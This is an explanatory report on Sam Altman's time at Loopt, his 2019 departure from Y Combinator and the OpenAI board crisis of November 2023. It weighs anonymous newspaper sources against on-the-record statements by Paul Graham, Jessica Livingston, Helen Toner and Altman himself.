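# Reporting on Sam Altman's time at Loopt and his exit from Y Combinator

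## Altman's three leadership posts and the OpenAI crisis of November 2023

Sam Altman, born in 1985, is an American entrepreneur and investor who has run OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, since 2019. He was chief executive of Loopt, a start-up whose phone app let friends see each other's locations on a map, from 2005 to 2012. He was then president of Y Combinator (YC), a Californian firm that invests in very young companies and coaches their founders, from 2014 to 2019. OpenAI's board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, but he returned within five days.

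The board said very little about its reasons, and journalists looked for them in Altman's past. The dispute over his earlier career began with two articles, one in the Washington Post on 22 November 2023 (the Post report) and one in the Wall Street Journal on 24 December 2023 (the Journal report). Both said that Altman had left YC under pressure, and the Journal report added that senior staff at Loopt had tried to have him removed. Paul Graham, who co-founded YC and picked Altman to lead it, denies that YC fired him. Much of the argument depends on what kind of organisation Loopt, YC and OpenAI each were, who could remove Altman from them, and what outsiders believed about his departures before November 2023.

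### Loopt, 2005 to 2012

Altman started Loopt as a second-year student at Stanford with fellow student Nick Sivo and, a little later, Alok Deshpande. He then dropped out to run it. According to the company profile in Xconomy's *Green Dot Acquires Loopt for $43,400,000* (2012), Loopt used GPS and other location technology to update a map on the user's phone with the positions of friends. The user could message nearby friends or get an automatic alert when one came near. The iPhone did not yet exist in 2005, so Loopt went through the phone companies, first Boost Mobile in 2006, then Sprint and Verizon. An iPhone version followed in July 2008, and two years later Loopt had 4 million registered users.

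Loopt got its first money from YC, as one of the first group of companies YC funded. Two venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and New Enterprise Associates, led the early rounds of $5 million and then $8.25 million, and Loopt eventually raised more than $30 million in total. According to Sequoia Capital's *YC Milestone*, a congratulatory note from 2014, Altman was still too young to drink legally when the firm proposed to celebrate the signing. Loopt's board included Greg McAdoo of Sequoia and Mike Ramsay, the founder of the television-recorder company TiVo. Since a company's board can dismiss its chief executive, they were among the people any discontented managers had to persuade.

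They never dismissed him. Steve Boom took over as Loopt's president in August 2010, but Altman was still chief executive when the company found a buyer. Green Dot (2012), a seller of prepaid debit cards, announced on 9 March 2012 that it would pay $43.4 million in cash for Loopt, in a press release that quotes "Loopt co-founder and CEO Sam Altman". Green Dot completed the purchase on 4 April.

About $9.8 million of the $43.4 million Green Dot paid for Loopt was set aside to retain key employees, which left roughly $33.6 million for everything else, not much more than investors had put in. Ohanian (2012), in *Loopt (YC S05) acquired by Green Dot for $43.4M*, wrote that Loopt's products would shut down and its 30 employees would become Green Dot's mobile development team in Silicon Valley. The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* called Loopt a failed start-up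 and the sale an "acquihire", a purchase made mainly to get the staff. Altman did not object to the description, and said he had been unhappy with how the company had gone. According to Hagy (2023), in *Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster and dramatic return could forecast even greater success*, he made about $5 million from the sale and put it into his own venture fund, Hydrazine Capital. Green Dot later gave him a seat on its board.

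Loopt did not fire Altman, although people sometimes say it did. The Journal reported that staff asked Loopt's board to remove him. If they did, the board refused.

### Y Combinator, and OpenAI beside it

Graham, a programmer and essayist, founded YC in 2005 with Jessica Livingston and others. It was an early start-up accelerator, a firm that takes in young companies in batches, gives each one a modest investment and a few months of intensive advice, and then introduces them to bigger investors. *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator* (Somerville, 2019) reports that by 2019 each admitted company received $150,000 and a three-month course that ended in a "Demo Day" before an audience of investors. Many founders applied less for the money than for introductions to Silicon Valley's venture capitalists. By early 2019, more than 2,000 start-ups had gone through the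 programme, including Airbnb, Dropbox, Stripe and Reddit.

YC called itself a partnership. Its partners interviewed applicants, chose the companies and advised them, while the president led the partners and decided what YC should become. Altman did not want the job at first because he did not think of himself as an investor. He told Stratechery that Graham persuaded him by arguing that running YC was "closer to running a company than being an investor", which Altman says proved true.

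Graham announced the handover on 21 February 2014. In *Sam Altman for President* (2014), he wrote that YC had to grow and that he was not the best person to grow it. He and Livingston thought Altman, then 28, was better suited to the job than anyone else they had met in nine years. Graham called him "fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent", and said that recruiting him had taken more than a year. Graham gave up the management but planned to keep holding office hours, YC's term for advice sessions with founders. This history is relevant to Graham's later dispute of the newspapers' account, because he was a YC founder who had known Altman since 2005 and had publicly chosen him in very warm terms.

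Under Altman's presidency, YC grew, set up a separate fund and training programme for more mature companies, expanded into China and began to back what Altman calls "hard tech": nuclear fusion and fission, synthetic biology and supersonic aircraft. He also wanted YC to pay for research, which led to OpenAI. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and to make it benefit everyone.

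Y Combinator and OpenAI overlapped from the start. VentureBeat's *Y Combinator president Sam Altman steps down to focus on OpenAI* puts OpenAI's initial funding at $1 billion and lists YC Research (YC's research arm), Livingston, Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman among the backers. In *YC Changes*, Altman named OpenAI as one of four groups that YC Research was supporting, alongside projects on basic income and cities. In September 2016, Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* introduced him as both president of YC and co-chairman of OpenAI. Altman has since told Stratechery that OpenAI started for him as one of six YC research projects and one of hundreds of companies he was spending time on, and that it took up more and more of his attention until he was "obsessed".

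For more than three years, Altman held demanding jobs at both YC and OpenAI, which YC had helped create. Doing both became harder in 2019. OpenAI had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing it needed, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take large investments from Microsoft and others. Altman became its chief executive.

### What the public knew about 2019

YC announced on 8 March 2019 that Altman was stepping down as president and would become its chairman. The change would let him "spend more time focusing on OpenAI", according to the YC blog post quoted in Modgil's *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator's President Sam Altman to step down*. Somerville, writing for Reuters, and VentureBeat both reported a career move, with other partners taking over the daily work. On 20 May, Altman (2019) wrote on YC's blog that Geoff Ralston, who had been a partner for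 eight years, would succeed him. Altman said he would remain an adviser, OpenAI had turned out "more exciting (and more complex)" than he had imagined, and he cared about YC more than he had expected to care about any organisation.

Neither announcement hints at a quarrel, and their version lasted for more than four years. Hagy's profile of Altman in Fortune, published on 21 November 2023, the day before the Post report, still described him as leaving YC to run OpenAI full-time. The only detail in the profile that does not quite fit that version is the remark that he left "amid a staff shakeup".

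The announcements are weak evidence of who decided that Altman should leave YC. Companies seldom say publicly that they have pushed an executive out. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) notes that the person leaving usually gets faint praise, silence, or a phrase about spending more time with the family. YC would probably have published something similar whether Altman had asked to go or Graham and Livingston had told him to. The posts do show that OpenAI was the stated reason from the beginning, not one invented after 2023.

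### 17 to 22 November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board also governed its for-profit subsidiary, and the board's independent directors owned no shares. In November 2023 it had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said that a review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in its duties, but gave no example. Robison (2023) pointed out the omission the same afternoon in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*. Brockman, who lost his place as chairman, resigned within hours, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. A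 leaked internal memo on Saturday ruled out "malfeasance" and spoke of a breakdown in communications, but did not explain further.

On Sunday the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI, offered Altman and Brockman a new research group and promised to hire anyone who followed them. By Monday evening 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported. The employees wrote that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Sutskever also signed, after publicly apologising for his part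 in the firing. Under a deal reached late on Tuesday, Altman returned as chief executive but without a board seat, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. The deal also provided for an independent investigation, according to a source in Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023).

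By then most of the directors who had accused Altman of a lack of candour were gone, and they had still not said what he had been less than candid about. Robison's article records several guesses from the first day: a split between OpenAI's profit-minded and non-profit-minded camps, how fast the company was spending money, and a separate investment fund that Altman was reportedly raising. Others suspected that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. A person familiar with the directors' thinking told Axios that there had been no single incident, only a growing sense among the majority that they could not trust what Altman told them.

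If the board's trust in Altman had eroded over months, reporters had no single hidden deal or concealed experiment to look for, and the people best placed to describe the loss of trust were not giving details. The employees' letter did not settle the matter either, since nearly the whole workforce had vouched for a man whom most of his board distrusted. People who had worked with Altman earlier could at least say whether they had come to distrust him as well. Dwoskin and Tiku (2023) connected his past to the firing in their Washington Post headline, *Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*.

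Looking for evidence in Altman's earlier leadership posts is reasonable, but it has a built-in bias. When reporters began asking about those posts, they already knew that one board had lost confidence in him, and a disagreement that might have seemed ordinary in 2019 could easily look like a precedent in 2023.

### Timeline

- **2005:** Altman co-founds Loopt, which joins YC's first batch of start-ups.
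- **9 March 2012:** Green Dot announces that it will buy Loopt, and completes the purchase on 4 April.
- **21 February 2014:** Graham names Altman president of YC.
- **December 2015:** OpenAI begins as a non-profit, with YC Research among its backers.
- **8 March 2019:** YC announces that Altman is stepping down as president.
- **20 May 2019:** Altman names Geoff Ralston as his successor.
- **Autumn 2023:** Sutskever sends OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page document about Altman (the Sutskever memo).
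- **17 November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman.
- **22 November 2023:** OpenAI announces Altman's return. The Washington Post publishes the Post report.
- **24 December 2023:** The Wall Street Journal publishes the Journal report.
- **March 2024:** OpenAI announces the outcome of the independent investigation, and Altman rejoins the board.
- **May 2024:** Toner gives her account of the firing. On 30 May Graham replies to the claim that YC fired Altman (Graham's 2024 statement).
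- **2025:** Sutskever testifies under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.
- **April 2026:** The New Yorker publishes an investigation of Altman's career.

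## What the two newspapers reported from unnamed sources

Almost all the criticism of Altman's earlier leadership in the Post and Journal reports came from unnamed sources, people whose identities the reporters knew but did not publish. Such sources can differ greatly in value, but newspapers often use "familiar with the matter" to describe both someone who was in the decisive meeting and someone who heard about it later from a colleague. The Post usually said how many sources it had, but the Journal usually did not.

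### The Post on Y Combinator

Three people familiar with the incident told Dwoskin and Tiku of the Post that Graham flew from Britain to San Francisco in 2019 to remove Altman from YC. The Post wrote that Graham was worried Altman put his own interests ahead of the organisation's. Nobody had published this before. Graham did not respond to the paper's request for comment. Gulf News also ran the report, under the title *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*.

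Two of those three people, and a fourth, said Altman had a reputation for favouring personal priorities over his official duties. They also said his absenteeism annoyed his peers and some of the start-ups he was supposed to be helping. Only one person said that the largest of these priorities was OpenAI, which Altman saw as his life's mission. A source described as "one of the people" called his management style "all about prioritizing what's in it for me".

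The Post also reported a complaint that Altman had personally invested in start-ups he found through YC, using a fund he had created with his brother Jack. This is a conflict of interest, because someone who helps choose and coach start-ups learns early which ones are doing well. The Post did not say how many sources it had for this complaint. It said the investments were unrelated to his removal in 2019, and that other founders did the same until YC limited the practice.

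The Post report's accusations of dishonesty concern OpenAI or no particular workplace, and none of its quoted remarks about YC accuses Altman of lying. One person who had worked closely with Altman described a pattern of subtle manipulation that set people against each other. The only critic named in the report is Geoffrey Irving, a machine learning researcher who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years and then moved to its competitor Google DeepMind. Irving had written on X that Altman was always nice to him but "lied to me on various occasions". The report mentions Loopt only twice, both times in praise from Altman's friends, and includes no complaints from Loopt's staff.

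### The Journal on Loopt

Those complaints first reached a wide audience a month later, in the Journal report. *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets* drew on interviews with dozens of executives, engineers, investors, friends of Altman, and current and former employees, but that total covers his whole career. For Loopt, the paper cited an unspecified number of "people familiar with the matter". According to them, a group of senior employees twice urged board members to fire Altman over what they called "deceptive and chaotic behavior".

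The complaints about chaos seem to have been mostly about side projects. Some executives said Altman pursued these at the expense of Loopt's main work and once diverted engineers to a gay dating app. Senior executives also told the board that Altman at times failed to tell the truth, sometimes about matters so small that one person compared them to paper cuts. At one point the executives threatened to leave unless the board removed him, but the board kept him, with the support of Sequoia's investors.

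The paper-cut comparison is hard to interpret. People who say untrue things when little is at stake may well do so out of habit, which would worry anyone who had to rely on them. But the Journal printed no example of a false statement by Altman at Loopt, so readers cannot tell whether the comparison refers to lies, optimistic forecasts or forgotten promises.

Mark Jacobstein, Loopt's former chief operating officer, spoke to the Journal under his own name. He said that when Altman imagines something to be true, "it sort of becomes true in his head". Jacobstein called this an extraordinary trait for very ambitious entrepreneurs, but said it might lead a person "to stretch" and could make others uncomfortable. He was describing someone who convinces himself rather than someone who knowingly deceives, though colleagues who act on what he tells them may be misled either way. His comment makes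 the complaints more believable, but it does not confirm that anyone took them to the board or that Jacobstein was among those who did.

Altman's reply also came through unnamed sources. People familiar with his thinking said he did not recall employee complaints beyond the normal annual review of the chief executive, which is not a denial. It would be odd for him to forget that his senior managers had threatened to resign, but the board may have kept the most serious complaints from him or passed them on in mild terms.

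### What later books and reporting add on Loopt

The fullest account of the revolt comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter (not the Hagy who profiled Altman for Fortune). Her 2025 biography, *The Optimist*, draws on more than 250 interviews, according to Prometheus Root. *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey — Summary*, a chapter-by-chapter digest, adds that she had access to internal emails and board documents. According to the digest, a dozen senior figures met Loopt's board at Sequoia in the spring of 2009 and in effect argued that Altman should no longer be chief executive.

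The 2009 dispute was largely about strategy. Loopt sold phone companies a service that made it cheaper to locate a handset, one of the few parts of its business with dependable revenue. Some engineers wanted to build on this service and eventually sell the company at a respectable price. Altman and his investors refused because they did not think it could become a very large business. He preferred to look for a new consumer product, a habit that critics inside the company called "shiny-object syndrome". They also thought he cared too little about profit and about the practical problems his changes of direction caused them.

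One of Altman's side projects was Loopt Mix, an app for meeting people nearby. According to the summary, some employees privately called it the company's gay dating app. This is probably the app the Journal meant, and if so, the newspaper described it using its critics' nickname.

Two former Loopt employees had started a mobile advertising company, AdWhirl, and a larger firm, AdMob, accused them of improperly taking code from its software tools. They had worked with that code at Loopt, and Altman was close to one of them. Altman denied knowing about it beforehand, and Sequoia helped arrange a settlement, but some of his staff remained suspicious of him.

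In the summary, the complaint that Altman was not always truthful about small things appears in an earlier chapter, on the years Loopt spent winning over the phone companies. That chapter also mentions a revolt that the board ignored. If these are the two appeals that the Journal reported, the first may have been mainly about honesty and the second about business strategy. "Deceptive and chaotic" would then describe two disputes with partly different causes.

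Hagey's account also helps explain why the board refused. The directors saw Altman's weaknesses but believed that replacing a founder at that stage usually destroyed more value than it created. Greg McAdoo, Sequoia's partner on the board, had another reason to keep Altman, who had introduced him to Graham and Livingston. Sequoia was using that connection to arrange an investment in YC. Because the directors had commercial reasons to keep Altman even if some of the complaints were true, their support for him does not show that the complaints were false.

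Hagey works for the Journal and may have spoken to some of the same people, so her book is not fully independent confirmation of the newspaper's report. It does give a season, a place and an approximate number of participants, which someone who was there could contradict. Jacobstein appears by name again, this time as an executive Sequoia had brought in to add experience, and he admired the scale of Altman's imagination. The summary does not name the dozen who went to the board.

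Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, also from 2025, adds less. According to a reader's notes on the book, *"Empire of AI" by Karen Hao*, accusations of dishonesty, manipulation and self-serving behaviour have followed Altman since Loopt. This is too general to be new evidence about what happened at Loopt.

The New Yorker returned to the subject in April 2026 after interviewing dozens of people, including Altman. Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman's Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* recounts that the magazine again wrote that senior Loopt employees had asked the board to fire him, this time over a lack of transparency. The magazine also reported that Aaron Swartz, a programmer in Altman's YC batch, had said that Altman could "never be trusted". Swartz died in 2013, so others had to relay the remark, which mentions no specific incident.

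### The Journal on Y Combinator

The Journal gave more detail than the Post about why YC's partners had turned against Altman. It reported that he had kept his own venture fund, Hydrazine, while barring other partners from running theirs. Those partners included Garry Tan, who later became YC's chief executive, and the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. Neither Tan nor Ohanian responded to the paper. The Journal also reported that Altman had set up YC Research without involving YC's longtime partners, who feared he was straying too far from the firm's core business.

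People familiar with the matter told the Journal that by early 2018 Altman was barely present at YC's headquarters in Mountain View and was spending more of his time at OpenAI. The partners began to lose faith in him, and YC's leaders then asked him to resign. Graham and Livingston commented on the record for the Journal's article and attributed the decision to Livingston.

The two newspapers agree that Altman left because people at YC wanted him to, and that his work on OpenAI was a large part of the reason. They differ over who acted. The Post reported that Graham travelled across the Atlantic to dismiss his protégé, while the Journal reported that "the firm's leaders" asked Altman to leave. Both accounts can be true if Graham delivered a decision that others had helped to make, but the Post's sources may also have overstated his role.

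Another of the Journal's claims about YC does bear on Altman's candour. The paper reported that, to smooth his exit, he proposed moving from president to chairman and announced the change in a post on YC's website before the partners had agreed to it. According to the Journal, they never did agree, and someone later removed the announcement from the post. The paper named no source for this. The account fits YC's two announcements in 2019, which made Altman first chairman and then only an adviser, but the change of title does not prove that the partners had never approved the first one. He might have announced a plan he believed they would accept, or they might have changed their minds.

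### Two explanations of the same career

Dwoskin and Tiku contrasted their findings with the most popular explanation of the OpenAI crisis, a battle between people who worried about safety and people who wanted to sell products. A person familiar with the board's proceedings told the Post that the directors voted as they did because Altman was trying to avoid any checks on his power. This person also said that during the talks about his return, Altman would not meet board candidates he did not already know. Someone familiar with Altman's thinking disputed that, saying he was willing to meet everyone on the shortlist except one person, whom he rejected on ethical grounds.

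On this reading, Altman showed the same self-interest and dislike of oversight at YC and at OpenAI. The Post also treated these as common faults in Silicon Valley. It compared the cult of personality around Altman with those around Sam Bankman-Fried at the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and Elon Musk at Twitter. It also noted that Altman's mentor Peter Thiel had long taught founders to fill their boards with allies.

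The Journal focused more on how Altman survived. Seetharaman (2023) wrote in *Altman's knack for dodging bullets*, the version published in the Indian newspaper Mint, that Altman had "lost the confidence of several top leaders" in all three organisations and had climbed higher each time with the help of powerful allies. At Loopt, Sequoia stood by him, and its leader Michael Moritz later helped arrange the company's sale to Green Dot, another Sequoia-backed company. In November 2023, the Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky and the investor Ron Conway advised Altman and made calls on his behalf.

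YC does not fit this pattern well, because nobody there rescued him and he lost the job. He rose afterwards because he already had another organisation to run, the one that had kept him away from YC.

Loopt and OpenAI resemble each other more closely, because at both companies senior staff reportedly went over Altman's head to the board with doubts about his honesty. At about the time that Sutskever complained to his fellow OpenAI directors, other senior executives raised similar concerns with them, and some considered leaving, according to people whom the Journal described as familiar with the discussions. Loopt's board included investors who hoped for a large return, whereas OpenAI's independent directors owned no shares, which may be part of the reason only OpenAI's board dismissed him.

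Altman's defenders spoke under their own names. Conway, who had known him since shortly after he founded Loopt, pointed to the OpenAI employees who were ready to follow him to Microsoft and told the Post, "I've never seen this kind of loyalty anywhere." Keith Rabois, an investor at Founders Fund whose wedding Altman had officiated, praised his eye for talent and his negotiating skill. Rabois said that if Altman was polarising, it was "because he is young, successful and ambitious, and people are envious".

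Patrick Chung, whose firm New Enterprise Associates had backed Loopt, told the Journal that he still saw the "intensely focused and brilliant person" he had met at 19. According to the summary of Hagey's book, Altman had insisted on a board seat for Chung as a condition of Loopt's first big investment, so Chung may have known a good deal about the revolt. He does not mention it in the quoted remark.

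The defenders who gave their names are friends and investors. A person can be a brilliant judge of start-ups and still mislead the people who work for him, so their testimony doesn't answer the charge that Loopt's executives made. It is also much easier to praise a powerful investor in public than to accuse him, so the critics' anonymity alone is not a good reason to discount what they said.

### From "asked to resign" to "fired before"

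Other outlets quickly shortened the story. In the Futurism article *This Apparently Wasn't the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*, Al-Sibai wrote that the Post had "revealed" that YC fired Altman and that Graham "did the sacking". She mentioned the three unnamed sources only after stating their claim as fact. The Post had partly encouraged this by writing that Graham gave Altman "the boot". The Journal later wrote, more carefully, that YC's leaders asked Altman to resign, which leaves open the possibility that he agreed to leave.

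Adding Loopt to the list produces "fired three times", which neither newspaper reported, since Loopt's board had kept him.

The reported reason for Altman's departure from YC has also changed. In 2023, the newspapers' sources mainly cited absence and divided loyalties. In 2026, Gizmodo wrote in its account of the New Yorker article that YC had removed him "due to mistrust". The New Yorker may have found people who said so, but "mistrust" makes his exit from YC sound much more like his removal from OpenAI than the 2023 reports did.

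When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, his lawyers used complaints from Altman's earlier career to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). One lawyer asked Altman whether people had repeatedly called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied, the Daily Journal reported.

### How far the unnamed sources can be trusted

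The pressure on Altman to leave YC is the best supported of the claims. Two competing newspapers reported it, and Graham and Livingston, who had no wish to embarrass him, confirmed part of it on the record. The flight from Britain is less certain. The Post attributed it to three people "familiar with the incident" but did not say whether any of them was present, and all three could have heard about it from one person.

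The revolt at Loopt probably happened too. The Journal cited more than one person, and Hagey later gave a date and a setting. Altman reportedly doesn't remember it, which is a weak answer to a specific story. But the sources may have had motives to criticize him. Some Loopt executives had lost an argument about the company's future, and some YC partners resented a rule against running their own funds. People with a grievance can be right, but they tend to remember the other side's worst moments.

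Whether Altman lied to his colleagues at Loopt is much harder to determine from these accounts, because the newspapers did not report what he told them, when he said it, or what he knew at the time. More unnamed people calling him deceptive would show that the opinion was widespread, but a single email containing a false statement, along with proof that he knew it was false, would be stronger evidence that he lied.

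## What Graham, Livingston and Altman have said on the record

Paul Graham, Jessica Livingston and Sam Altman should know better than any unnamed source how Altman's presidency of YC ended, and all three have spoken publicly about his time there. Graham has said the most about the exit, responding to reports in December 2023, May 2024 and April 2026 and giving more detail each time.

### December 2023: "agreed immediately"

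Graham first replied in the Journal report. "If anyone 'fired' Sam, it was Jessica, not me," he told the newspaper. He added that "fired" was the wrong word because Altman had "agreed immediately". Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and co-founder, confirmed this.

A month earlier, the Post had reported that Graham flew in from Britain to remove Altman. Graham told the Journal that Livingston had that role, but he did not deny that someone at YC had told Altman to leave. Altman's quick agreement is also a poor reason to reject the word "fired", since executives often resign as soon as their employer asks because the alternative is worse. But the speed suggests that Altman was not desperate to keep the job, which makes sense if he already preferred OpenAI.

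Graham doesn't mention a choice between YC and OpenAI in either remark. Just before quoting him, the Journal wrote that YC's leaders had asked Altman to resign. Either Graham told the reporters that Altman was free to stay and the Journal summarized him badly, or he left out what became his main point five months later.

### Toner's podcast interview, May 2024

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman from OpenAI, brought up YC again on The TED AI Show podcast. She shared the episode on 28 May 2024, calling it her first long interview since OpenAI's investigation closed, according to Fortune (2024).

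Most of Toner's accusations concerned her own time as a director. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, although he kept presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures on several occasions. According to Toner, after she co-wrote a research paper he disliked, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She said that in October 2023 two executives told the board that they could not trust Altman either, and sent screenshots and other documentation.

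Toner also gave her own explanation of the employees' letter, which Altman's friends cite as proof of loyalty. She said staff heard early on that either Altman would return or the company would be destroyed. Some employees, she said, were about to make a lot of money from a share sale, and others feared he would retaliate if they opposed him.

Her comments about YC and Loopt are different because she was relying on the press. She introduced both stories as "reporting that has come out since November". She said it had come out that YC had fired Altman, which was "hushed up at the time". At Loopt, she said, the management team had "apparently" gone to the board twice and asked it to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". The Journal had printed the same phrase five months earlier and had also reported two appeals to the board.

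Toner is therefore not an independent witness to either story. She didn't claim to have spoken to anyone from YC or Loopt, and she made both stories slightly stronger than the Journal had. She referred to the management team where the Journal had described a group of senior employees, and she said Altman was fired where the Journal had said he was asked to resign. Because she had inside knowledge of OpenAI, listeners could easily assume she also had inside knowledge of YC and Loopt.

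She brought them up to show that the trouble at OpenAI was not "specific to the personalities on the board". Altman's exit from YC supports that argument only if he lost his job there for similar reasons. If YC's founders objected only to his having two jobs, his exit gives very little evidence about whether OpenAI's directors were right to distrust him.

### Graham's 2024 statement

Graham replied on 30 May 2024 with a post on X, without mentioning Toner. The technology writer John Gruber reproduces it in full in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man*. Graham wrote that Altman had run both YC and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Livingston told him that YC would need a new president if he was going to work at OpenAI full-time, and he agreed. Graham added that he and Livingston would also have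 accepted Altman staying at YC and handing OpenAI to another chief executive. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," he wrote.

This agrees with what he told the Journal, that Livingston raised the matter and Altman accepted. It adds the reason and the alternative, which matter because an employer who asks someone to give up a second full-time job is not necessarily unhappy with him.

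Even so, it was an ultimatum, and people who call it a firing have a point. By Graham's account, OpenAI had already announced that Altman would be its chief executive when Livingston spoke to him, so she could probably guess which job he would pick. An employer can also offer a choice to get rid of someone politely. Livingston and Graham were not doing that if they would have welcomed Altman back full-time, but so far the only evidence that they would have is Graham's word.

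### Livingston's interview with Altman

In late 2024, Livingston and the YC lawyer Carolynn Levy interviewed Altman on their podcast, The Social Radars. It was a good opportunity for Livingston to give her own version of his exit, but nobody mentioned how or why he had left YC. She introduced him as YC's president "from 2014 to 2019" and recalled asking him to take over when Graham retired. They discussed the start-ups he had recruited and his fights with investors on founders' behalf, which he called the most emotionally taxing part of the job. Levy asked for his fondest memories of YC, and then Livingston said they had to "shift gears" to OpenAI.

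The conversation was warm throughout. After Altman had gone, Livingston told Levy that Altman had "always been remarkable". She seems unlikely to have invited him and talked like that if she believed he had cheated her. But people do forgive each other, and five years had passed, so the interview is better evidence of their friendship in 2024 than of her reasons in 2019.

Levy had been Altman's lawyer when he ran Loopt and had often attended its board meetings. She remembered being bored by the updates on the phone companies and thinking Altman looked stressed. He said he had been "incredibly bored" too, and had learned never again to depend on selling to a few companies with total control over his future. This fits Keach Hagey's account of the 2009 dispute over Loopt's strategy. Neither Levy nor Altman mentioned the staff's appeals to the board. Levy may have missed the meeting where they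 came up, and as Loopt's lawyer she might not have been free to discuss them.

Altman was more forthcoming about November 2023. He said he had tried to get another director off OpenAI's board "in a way that I think I didn't handle well". The remark supports part of Toner's account, though he didn't name her or admit to lying. He also admitted that when two directors first discussed his return, he demanded that the whole board resign at once, and said he was not proud of it.

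### The New Yorker and Graham's replies, April 2026

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker wrote the longest account of Altman's exit from YC that contradicts Graham's. They spoke to more than a hundred people for their investigation, according to *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a WNYC Studios radio interview with the two. The part about YC, which Daring Fireball quotes at length, draws on conversations with several YC founders and partners and on material from the time.

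According to Farrow and Marantz's account in the New Yorker, several YC partners were so frustrated with Altman by 2018, before OpenAI had a for-profit subsidiary, that they complained to Graham. Graham and Livingston then apparently had a frank conversation with Altman. Afterwards Graham began telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting. Altman told some partners that he would give up the presidency and become chairman. Farrow and Marantz wrote that Graham had been "unambiguous" in private that YC removed Altman because the partners mistrusted him. They also reported that Graham once told YC colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time."

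Graham told the magazine before publication, "We didn't have the legal power to fire anyone," and said that all he and Livingston could do was "apply moral pressure". If so, YC did not fire Altman the way OpenAI's board did, by voting to remove him against his will. But Graham and Livingston would not have needed to apply pressure if Altman had been happy to go. The phrase fits both the ultimatum in Graham's 2024 statement and the New Yorker's claim that Altman was slow to leave.

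After the article appeared, Graham denied on X that he and Livingston had removed Altman because partners distrusted him. He said he kept insisting on this because it was "so annoying to read false accounts of my own actions", not to defend Altman.

Graham also explained the remark about lying. He recalled that after Altman resigned, a partner mentioned that he and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran YC. Graham replied that Altman had said all the partners were happy, so he was "either out of touch or lying ...". Graham wrote that every YC president tends to say the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor had been wrong about it too. He and Livingston had since learned to ask the partners directly.

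Graham's version of the remark is much milder than the New Yorker's. He says he offered two explanations for one false assurance, while the magazine quotes him accusing Altman of constant lying. Someone who heard him say "lying to us" could have remembered the accusation and forgotten the alternative. Graham was recalling a private conversation from years earlier and had reason to remember it as mild. Even in his version, some partners were unhappy, Altman had told the founders otherwise, and Graham thought Altman might have lied.

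Altman may have known that his assurance about the partners was false, or he may never have asked. Farrow told WNYC Studios that Altman talks about the deep roots of his people pleasing and is now coming to terms with the consequences of taking it to an extreme. A people pleaser might well tell Graham and Livingston what they hoped to hear. Mark Jacobstein's remark about Altman's imagination at Loopt suggests something similar. Neither observation shows whether Altman believed the assurance.

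The two accounts also conflict over dates, which may be easier to settle. In Graham's account, he seems to have learned that the partners were unhappy only after Altman resigned, and he told them that Altman had said the opposite. In the New Yorker's account, partners had complained to Graham by 2018, in which case he would probably have known already. Graham may have had two such conversations and mentioned only one, or the magazine's sources may have misdated theirs. A 2018 email from a partner complaining to Graham would largely settle the question. It would also make it less convincing that OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary was the original reason for asking Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

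In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Graham had misdescribed the New Yorker's account and failed to contradict it. This is partly right. The magazine reported that Altman agreed to leave after a frank conversation, which Graham has also said, and it quoted Graham's 2024 statement fairly. But Graham does contradict the magazine on why Altman left. The New Yorker attributes the "mistrust" explanation to Graham's private remarks, and Graham says publicly that this explanation is false. In the posts that Gruber quotes, Graham does not say whether he ever gave it in private, apart from his account of the "lying" remark.

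### Altman's own account

Altman says that YC never fired him and has repeated this under oath. He told the New Yorker that he did not resist leaving. He may have left willingly because, as he told Stratechery, he had wanted to run a laboratory working on artificial general intelligence. But he also had something to lose by leaving, since he called the YC presidency "the best job in tech" while he held it.

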